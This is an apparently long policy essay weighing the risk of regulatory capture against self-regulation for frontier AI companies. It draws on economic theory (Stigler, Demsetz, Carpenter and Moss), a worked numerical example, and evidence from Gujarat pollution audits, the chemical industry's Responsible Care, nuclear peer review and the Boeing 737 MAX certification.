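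Stigler thought that industries would usually rather have the government limit their competitors than give them cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His favorite example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In trucking, federal regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

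Voters put up with this because they rarely decide such questions directly. Stigler believed a direct and informed vote would have rejected the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. But a referendum on every such policy would be far too expensive, so people elect representatives with wide discretion. A small group with a lot at stake can influence those representatives more easily than millions of people who each lose a few dollars can.

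Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, a point that popular versions of his theory often leave out. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. So the theory doesn't predict that the biggest AI companies will get everything they want. The revenue tests in the California and New York laws, which spare small developers, could reflect the influence of small firms or only a desire to keep costs down.

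Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article now identified with it. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The more damaging criticism is that Stigler wanted to infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. Every policy benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one and can accuse the winner of having bought the policy.

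A regulation can protect the public and also favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their cost drove many small banks out of business. Anyone judging a rule that helps large firms also has to ask what would happen without it.

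### Comparing real institutions with real ones

The economist Harold Demsetz centered a 1969 article on that question. He was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had shown ways in which a free market might produce too little innovation. Demsetz conceded that an ideal government could improve matters, but objected that Arrow had not shown that an actual government would, according to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*. He used the term "nirvana approach" for condemning a flawed institution because it falls short of an ideal. He wanted people to compare the real alternatives with each other, which he called a comparative institution approach, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021).

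This argument is usually made against regulators, but it applies equally to their opponents. Evidence that AI companies cut corners does not show that a federal agency would do better, nor does a list of bad agencies show that company promises would. Sacks and Amodei each have a strong case against the other's preferred institution but a weaker case for their own.

Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003), in *The New Comparative Economics*, offer a way to make the comparison. They count two kinds of loss. "Disorder" is the harm that private people and companies do to one another, through theft, fraud, accidents and monopoly pricing. "Dictatorship" is the harm done by the state and its agents, which includes using a regulator to keep out competitors. They then rank four ways to control business by how much power each gives the state:

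- market discipline, in which a firm behaves well to keep its reputation;
- lawsuits by people the firm has harmed;
- regulation by a public agency;
- state ownership.

Each step along the list reduces disorder but increases the risk of dictatorship. A society should therefore give the state more power only if the added power prevents more private harm than it creates in public abuse. Djankov and colleagues conclude that regulation is necessary only where neither the market nor the courts can control disorder. Their case for regulation is strongest where one side is much more powerful than the other, as when a company sells shares to investors who know little about it.

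Frontier AI seems to meet that condition. A person harmed by a misused model would have to sue one of the world's richest companies and prove what went wrong inside a system that only the company understands. But Djankov and colleagues describe an option between lawsuits and regulation, in which the government writes specific rules and private people enforce them in court. Congress could, for example, require developers to publish their test results truthfully and let injured people sue over false ones. The plaintiff would have less to prove, and no official would have to approve anything. That would address part of the worry about capture, but it would do little about a disaster whose damage exceeded the company's assets.

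Under the framework, the losses are likely to vary by country and by activity, and nobody has measured them for AI. AI could also increase both kinds of loss, because a more capable model can do more damage in private hands and gives a government that controls access to it more power to abuse.

### How much corruption is worth tolerating

In *The Choice between Market Failures and Corruption*, Acemoglu and Verdier (2000) asked whether a government should ever accept some corruption to fix a market failure. In their model, every firm produces output worth *y* and can spend an extra *e* on a cleaner method that brings other people a benefit of *β*. Even if *β* is larger than *e*, no firm adopts the method voluntarily, because it would pay the whole cost and get almost none of the benefit.

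The government therefore needs inspectors, who would otherwise be doing productive work, and it cannot fine a firm more than the firm has. If the inspectors are honest, the model implies that intervention is worthwhile only if *β* is greater than *e* + √(*ey*). Suppose *y* is 9 and *e* is 1. The clean method is worth having if it brings other people a benefit of more than 1, but worth enforcing only if it brings them more than 4. If the benefit is between 1 and 4, the government should leave the market failure alone, even though nobody is corrupt.

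Acemoglu and Verdier then suppose that inspectors can take bribes. The government can discourage bribery by paying high wages, which inspectors lose if they are caught. But some inspectors are harder to catch than others, and the government can't tell which, so it would have to overpay everyone to keep them all honest. If the market failure is serious and few inspectors are dishonest, the government does better to tolerate some bribery. A corruption scandal therefore doesn't prove that an agency should close. This argument fails when most officials are corrupt, and Acemoglu and Verdier doubt that it could excuse the licensing of private businesses in Lima or the widespread corruption in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos.

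The model also applies to the design of an AI agency. The fewer inspectors an agency has, the larger its fines must be to deter bad behavior, and the more a firm can gain by bribing an inspector to avoid one. By the same logic, developers would have less reason to bribe an agency that inspects them often and imposes moderate penalties than an official who decides once a year whether a product worth billions may go on sale.

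The model assumes that the government itself wants only the public good and that the trouble comes from its employees, so it does not cover a president or party that wants to misuse the agency.

### Weak capture and strong capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) distinguishes between weak and strong capture, which is useful for the AI debate. Under weak capture, special interests make a regulation less useful than it should be, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regulator, so only strong capture supports the claim that a bad regulator is worse than none.

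In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter define capture as strong when *B* − *K* − *C* is less than *η*, where *B* is the regulation's benefits, *K* is its costs, *C* is the damage that capture does to it, and *η* is the net benefit a policy must reach to be worth choosing over the alternative. The more a regulation's benefits exceed its costs, therefore, the more capture it can withstand and still be worth choosing.

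Carpenter and Moss also set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry deliberately caused at least an appreciable part of that move, not just that it had a motive. By this standard, several famous cases look doubtful. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers blamed the existing stations, which wanted to keep rivals out, but listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception good.

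Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, which is reassuring, but they admit that their standard may miss some real cases because companies seldom write down improper intentions. The agencies in their book are also mostly old American ones that had years to build expertise and a reputation, which a new AI agency would lack. A second ProMarket essay similarly concludes that capture alone rarely justifies full deregulation, but warns that capture is difficult to measure.

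### Four routes to harm

People who warn of a bad AI regulator often have different dangers in mind. A rule that protects against one may not protect against another.

Stigler's main concern is **barriers to entry**. If complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent. A revenue test can exempt small firms, as the state laws do, but it would be less help to companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If a license required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no company of any size could comply after publishing the weights.

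A regulator can do harm by giving people false assurance. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected.

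With AI, a hospital or a bank might drop its own checks because a model had passed a government test, or legislators might think the problem solved. Even an honest agency can pass a dangerous product if it has too few engineers. Critics usually cite the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing. Private arrangements carry the same risk. The September accord lets a company say that an independent auditor has checked its controls, even if the controls are weak.

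Officials who can approve or block a model can use that power to reward political friends and punish critics. Licensing creates the most opportunity for this, and secret criteria make it harder to detect. The administration's dealings with Anthropic have already made this worry concrete. But even without an AI regulator, a president can pressure a company through purchasing, security powers and investigations. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

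Legislators can choose a bad rule in good faith, and it can become hard to change once companies adapt to it. The economist Kip Viscusi gave the example of limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had paid for the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that ordinary political inertia or public support could also explain why the limits stayed. An AI law that relies on a threshold of training operations is at particular risk, because the threshold may soon mean little. An expiry date or a compulsory review would help if officials could both raise and lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act lets them only raise it.

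### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates about AI. Suppose a technology would cause 100 units of harm without rules. A sound regulator would prevent 40 of them, while a captured one would add 10 by any of the four routes. Running and complying with either regulator would cost the equivalent of 8 units.

If *p* is the chance that the regulator is captured, the expected net gain from regulating is 40(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 8, or 32 − 50*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 0.64. On these assumptions, regulating is better than not regulating even if capture is somewhat more likely than not.

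Now suppose that self-regulation already yields a net gain of 13. Regulation now has to yield more than 13, instead of more than zero, to be an improvement, so the limit falls to 0.38. This illustrates Demsetz's point that the same regulator can be better than nothing but worse than the arrangement it replaces.

In Moss and Carpenter's formula, *B* is 40 and *K* is 8, so capture becomes strong when it does more than 32 of damage. Here it does 50, because the regulator goes from removing 40 to adding 10. The limits move a good deal when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

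| Assumption | Highest chance of capture at which regulation beats no rules | Highest chance at which it beats self-regulation worth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| A sound regulator removes 60 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| A sound regulator removes only 20 | 0.40 | Never beats it |
| A captured regulator adds 30 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| A captured regulator is merely useless | 0.80 | 0.48 |
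| A captured regulator still removes 10 | Always beats it | 0.63 |
| Either regulator costs 16 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

A captured regulator that still removes 10 is only weakly captured. It does more good than it costs, so regulation beats no rules however likely capture is. An honest but weak agency, which removes only 20 even when it isn't captured, is better than nothing if capture is unlikely. But it does worse than decent self-regulation even if nobody ever captures it.

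Higher stakes strengthen the case for regulation only modestly, because they increase both the value of a sound regulator and the harm done by a captured one. If every harm and benefit were ten times as large and the regulator still cost 8, the highest probability of capture at which having a regulator is better than having no rules would rise only from 0.64 to about 0.78.

The example also assumes that companies give up all their own safeguards once a regulator arrives, but they would probably keep some. If half of the 13 survived, the limit would rise from 0.38 to 0.51. But some companies may behave well only because they fear regulation, in which case a firm promise never to regulate would reduce the 13.

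### The argument in the technology industry

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist at Benchmark, did much to popularize Stigler among founders and investors. In a talk at the All-In Summit in September 2023, he described how established companies in telecommunications and health care had used regulation against newcomers, and warned that the same could happen in AI. He titled the talk "2,851 Miles" after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, which he thought had been good for innovation.

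By 2025 the argument had become an accusation against one company, Anthropic. In a post on X that October, David Sacks wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. The next month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a senator alarmed by an Anthropic report on AI-assisted hacking that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun thought they wanted to regulate open models out of existence. LeCun had an interest as well, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on such models.

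Amodei replied to the accusations in October 2025 by pointing out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main duties. This is a good defense of SB 53 but a weaker one of the bill Sacks attacked in October 2026, whose lower computing threshold could cover many more developers.

The case against Anthropic is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The company has a motive and has lobbied openly, but its critics also have to show that the rules it wants would serve the public badly. Several of those rules would burden Anthropic itself the most, such as giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Suspicion of the waiting periods is more plausible, because they could help whichever company is ahead when they begin.

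*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, makes a more general case against a central regulator. Ball warns that AI companies could capture it, even without corruption, and that so could the many groups whose income AI may threaten, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. Under pressure from these groups, a regulator might block useful products in the name of safety. This danger grows with the regulator's remit. Bar associations would lobby an agency that could decide whether AI may give legal advice, but they would have little reason to lobby one that only tested whether models could help with biological weapons.

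Ball instead proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. This would spread power more widely, but developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient certifier. The government would need enough expertise to notice when a certifier is too lenient and withdraw its authority, so the plan still requires a competent public body.

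Supporters of regulation worry about capture too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, the journalist Timothy Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Evidence of capture in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI meets all three. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to experts, most of whom work for the AI companies.

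In the best-known study of the subject, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. They asked what would count as capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned the capture of academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Gurley feared nearly the opposite. Because the study records what 17 informed people believed early in the debate, it cannot establish how often companies succeeded.

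*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. The study covers public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. It began with 13,698 comments, removed very short ones, duplicates and mass campaigns, and used AI models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

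Business commenters supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. A small group of organizations accounted for more than half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

The word "alone" matters because a company that can get a meeting with a senior official has less need to write a well-referenced comment. Tran and colleagues also counted the evidence submitted but didn't measure whether it changed the outcome. They cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. So the study weakens one theory of how AI companies might capture an agency but leaves the others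 open.

### Donations, and whether inaction can be bought

Companies often want less regulation, though much of the argument about capture assumes they want more. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets rules weakened, repealed or left unenforced against the public interest, and they think this has been more common in recent decades than Stigler's kind. One method is preemption, as when two federal banking regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Trump's attempts to override state AI laws are similar in form, but this does not prove that the motive is the same.

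In 2025 MAGA Inc., a political action committee allied with Trump, received some of its largest individual donations from people who run or invest in AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million, federal election records show. In September 2026 Brockman signed the accord that left companies to regulate themselves.

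People with a large stake in AI policy gave a great deal of money to a committee that supports Trump, who makes much of that policy, so it is reasonable to ask who got meetings and what was said in them. But the donations do not prove that the money changed a decision. Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's AI order and did so on his first day in office, so donors could have been backing a president who already agreed with them. The Brockmans also gave as individuals, and their reasons may have had nothing to do with safeguards.

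Stronger evidence would be a policy change soon after a donation or private request, with no better explanation, or a message linking the change to the donation or request. Trump's retreat from the May draft of his order is worth examining, but the signed version kept the review and set an access period shorter than the draft's but longer than some industry officials had wanted. That looks like a compromise, which lobbying may have influenced without dictating.

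Money can also support regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. The Brockmans' donation does not prove corrosive capture, just as Anthropic's does not prove the kind Stigler described. But together they show that the decision not to regulate is as open to influence from money as the decision to regulate, so leaving AI without a regulator does not keep special interests out of policy.

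### Making capture less likely

Moss and Carpenter object to treating deregulation as the only cure for regulatory capture. They compare this to a cardiologist preventing heart failure only by killing the patient. American agencies already have defenses against capture. They usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, courts can strike down decisions that lack a sound basis, and a White House office reviews the costs and benefits of major rules. Reporters also help, since mine safety regulators become more aggressive after a widely publicized disaster.

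Current federal arrangements for AI use few of these defenses. The NSA's threshold is classified, the review framework is unpublished, and a developer has no stated way to appeal a designation. Some secrecy about hacking tests is unavoidable, but Congress could still require the NSA to show its criteria to a court or cleared outside experts, and it could publish how many models the government reviewed and how long each review took.

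Moss and Carpenter also collect proposals for keeping an agency's thinking independent, such as recruiting people from varied backgrounds, consulting academic experts, giving consumer groups a formal role, and appointing staff to argue against the prevailing view. These measures address what the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials sincerely come to see the world as the industry does. Bribery laws can't prevent this, and it is a real possibility in AI, where regulators, evaluators and company researchers often know each other and share assumptions.

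Another common proposal is to divide power among several regulators, so that a company would have to capture them all. This works less well when regulators lack expertise. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in very complex industries, even honest regulators may depend on companies because they don't understand the subject well enough. If so, splitting a small number of experts among several agencies would make each one more dependent. Three departments already share the federal review of AI models, while CAISI tests models separately on a small budget.

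### Weakness as a reason to build capacity

A regulator that relies on companies for information will often make decisions that please them, and an outsider may mistake this for capture. Limiting the companies' influence is the remedy for capture, but if the problem is that the government doesn't understand AI, McCarty's argument implies that it should hire and train people. McCarty recommends career paths for specialists that depend less on the industry they regulate. In AI, this would mean salaries and computing resources good enough to keep them from leaving for a developer after a year.

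In the worked example, if the chance of capture is 0.5, regulation yields an expected gain of 7, compared with 13 from self-regulation. If spending another 4 on expert staff and outside review cut the chance of capture to 0.25, the gain from regulation would rise to 15.5, making it the better choice. If the same spending cut the chance only to 0.4, the gain would be 8, and self-regulation would still be better.

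Building a capable agency takes years, and it could do harm in the meantime if it has powers it isn't competent to use. Congress could reduce that risk by starting with duties that take less judgment to enforce, such as reporting incidents and preserving test records. It could add the power to block models once the agency has shown it can evaluate them. Opponents of regulation can fairly reply that agencies seldom admit they are not ready, and that Congress tends to grant powers in a hurry after a disaster. Both objections are reasons to hire the experts before a disaster happens.

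## Evidence from other industries

Researchers have tested parts of the argument about regulators and self-regulation in other industries. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where economists changed the rules for pollution auditors at some factories, chosen at random, but not others. The evidence on self-regulation, and on company employees who act for a regulator, is weaker because nobody randomly assigned companies to those arrangements.

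### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor had to measure the factory's emissions and report them to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

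By 2009 the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) attributes this to a conflict of interest. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing the client. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, but a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

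The researchers worked with the board on a randomized trial at 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits, typically about six days later.
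- In the second year the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. The engineers also took readings at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 percent did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials. The auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, where only 19 percent belonged. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen them. Even under the new rules, auditors skewed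 the results a little, putting 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat visits.

Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Truthful audits worked in Gujarat because the board was ready to act on them. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or power to almost 10 percent of plants at least temporarily.

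The main weakness of the trial is that the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and who checked the work all at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the board made random assignment compulsory in 2015. But a government that copied only random assignment could not count on the same effect.

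The September accord's auditor clause lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors, much as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. But even the old system had a legal limit to measure against and a regulator who received the report, and the clause provides neither. The small number of frontier developers makes the conflict of interest worse, since an auditor that offends one of six possible clients risks losing a large part of its market. Anthropic's June proposal, under which someone other than the company would rate and assign evaluators, is much closer to what worked in Gujarat, but it would need several competent audit firms to choose from.

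Repeat checks could be easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can run the same test on an exact copy of a model, whereas a chimney's output changes from day to day. Interpreting the result is harder. Gujarat's auditors could compare a reading with a legal limit, but AI has no comparable threshold between a safe model and a dangerous one.

### Doubling the number of inspections

The same economists also tested what happens when government inspectors visit more often. They randomly chose 481 of 960 plants in Gujarat for extra inspections. According to J-PAL, each of the 481 was certain to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The board could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits. The average number of inspections roughly doubled, from two a year to four.

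Plants chosen for extra visits were cited for violations more than twice as often as the others, but inspectors did not find more of the extreme polluters, according to a working-paper version of the study by Duflo and colleagues. The final version, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), reported that compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the random visits went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. They estimated that inspections the board chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation based on the trial's data, so it is less certain than the trial's direct results. They also found that the board knew little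 about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

This finding points to a drawback of one common remedy for capture, giving officials less discretion. Officials can use discretion to favor friends, but those in Gujarat used much of theirs to pursue the worst offenders. Congress would lose some of that benefit if it wrote an AI agency's inspection schedule into law.

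There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI agency could visit them all, and choosing among companies would matter less than choosing which models and dangers to examine. The lack of penalties is a bigger obstacle. The researchers suspected that the effect in Gujarat was weak partly because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty, and the voluntary federal review of AI models carries no penalty. More federal testing would produce more information, but the trial gives little reason to expect companies to behave differently unless somebody can act on that information.

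### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies began regulating themselves after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

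Members had to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to reduce waste continually, but it decided by how much, and it could comply by saving office paper or by redesigning a factory. Each company graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but in the program's first decade it never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

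In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and between 130 and 160 of those firms were members of Responsible Care. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

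The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than their peers. Membership did not make them improve faster. After adjusting for differences such as size, King and Lenox found that non-members' yearly rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rate rose by only about 2. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the decade. Lenox credited the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

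King and Lenox thought some companies had used the program as cover. Membership made a poor performer look like everyone else and gave it a partial defense after an accident, since the company could say it had followed the industry's standard practice.

The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm's emissions improvement relative to its peers before and after it joined or left the program, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, or made the cheap improvements earlier. The program could also have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it, and comparing members with non-members would then hide some of its benefit. The study measured routine emissions, not accidents, which were the reason the program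 existed.

The industry later tightened the rules. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification. King now lists outside checks and the threat of government regulation among the features of programs that work, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

Responsible Care failed to make its members improve faster because companies could break their promises without being caught or penalized. The September accord makes violations easier to detect by requiring an external auditor, but it does no more to penalize them. AI has one advantage, which is that each company in a group of six has more to gain from protecting the industry's reputation, and can more easily see who is cheating, than a company in an association of 180.

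A shared reputation gives companies only a limited incentive to improve safety. AI companies share one to some extent, since a disaster at any of them could bring strict laws for all. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that such codes arise in industries that the public regards as unsafe or unable to control themselves, and frontier AI is plausibly one. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its reputation through public relations as well as through safer factories. A polluter may lose only goodwill, unlike a fishing village that overfishes and runs out of fish.

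King and Lenox could do their study only because a law made factories publish their emissions in the same form. No similar law exists for AI. California's yearly summaries of safety incidents, due from 2027, will be anonymized, so researchers cannot use them to compare companies that signed the accord with those that didn't.

### Peer review at nuclear power plants

Self-regulation has a better reputation in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant staff to inspect other companies' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book based on more than a hundred interviews, Joseph Rees judged INPO a surprising success. He described appalling safety practices before the accident and credited INPO with much of the improvement afterward.

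INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had far fewer members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, put the number at 27 in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The report says the companies gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change" because each knew that any one company's actions could affect all the others.

The most important difference was the commission, the licensing agency that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally kept its findings private, but King and Lenox note that it twice passed an assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO's inspectors therefore risked having the commission close the plant.

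The companies also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers, the owners of the other reactors must help pay. Jack Devanney, a blogger hostile to the commission, argues that this shared liability pushed the companies to create INPO without a government order. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. He also considers INPO's inspectors much better than the government's, and he may be right about their practical knowledge. But Congress imposed the shared liability he admires.

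Rees's account has no comparison group, and others were less impressed by the same system. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concluded in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the nuclear industry could not be trusted to regulate itself, and reported that many observers thought the industry had captured the commission. In 2017 the industry proposed replacing the commission's engineering inspections with self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*. Companies that do well under self-regulation may come to think the regulator is unnecessary, even if self-regulation works partly because of it.

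Frontier AI has few companies, just as INPO has few members, but the two have little else in common. AI developers don't need a federal license, so no agency can withdraw one. No law makes Google pay for an accident at Meta. Regulation also limited competition among the electric utilities, so they could show each other their methods without losing customers. An engineer from one AI company who inspected a rival's training system would learn valuable trade secrets.

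Congress could require frontier developers to contribute to a common fund for damage beyond what one company could pay, which would give each a financial reason to care how the others behave. An industry body like the one Jay Clayton of the SI Force has considered could then inspect its members and refer the worst cases to an agency with the power to stop a model. Without the fund and the agency, the industry body would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program more than the nuclear industry's INPO.

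### Boeing employees who acted for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration, a strong regulator, handed much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two such sensors, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

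The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design. Under a program it adopted in 2005, it can let a manufacturer's employees do part of this work on its behalf. The program was meant for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that the agency's engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical, but the FAA came to use it much more broadly. At first the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

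An 18-month congressional investigation described the results in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The investigators found four instances in which Boeing employees with this role failed to represent the FAA's interests:

- In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's minutes warned that calling it a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact".
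- Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a situation the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The investigators found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
- In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the same combination that later brought down both planes. The concerns never reached the FAA.
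- One knew that Boeing was delivering planes with a warning that did not work, and did not report it.

These employees had reasons to keep quiet. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room.

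The FAA made mistakes too. Its managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favor. FAA officials agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing's managers had approved a more powerful version of it hours earlier. The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA had no good way to decide how many people it needed to oversee the program, and that the FAA's findings often concerned paperwork errors.

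The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which called the outcome "regulatory capture". The findings should not be dismissed as partisan, because the staff had about 600,000 pages of records and the committee went on to consider a bipartisan reform bill. But investigators who start from a disaster will find failures, and the staff did not examine how often the same program had worked. Between 2010 and 2018, while delegation was routine, American airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. Capture in the 737 MAX case was serious, but that record makes it hard to believe that passengers would have been safer without the FAA.

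The investigators thought this safety record had also made Boeing and the FAA complacent. An AI developer that has never had a catastrophe could become complacent too.

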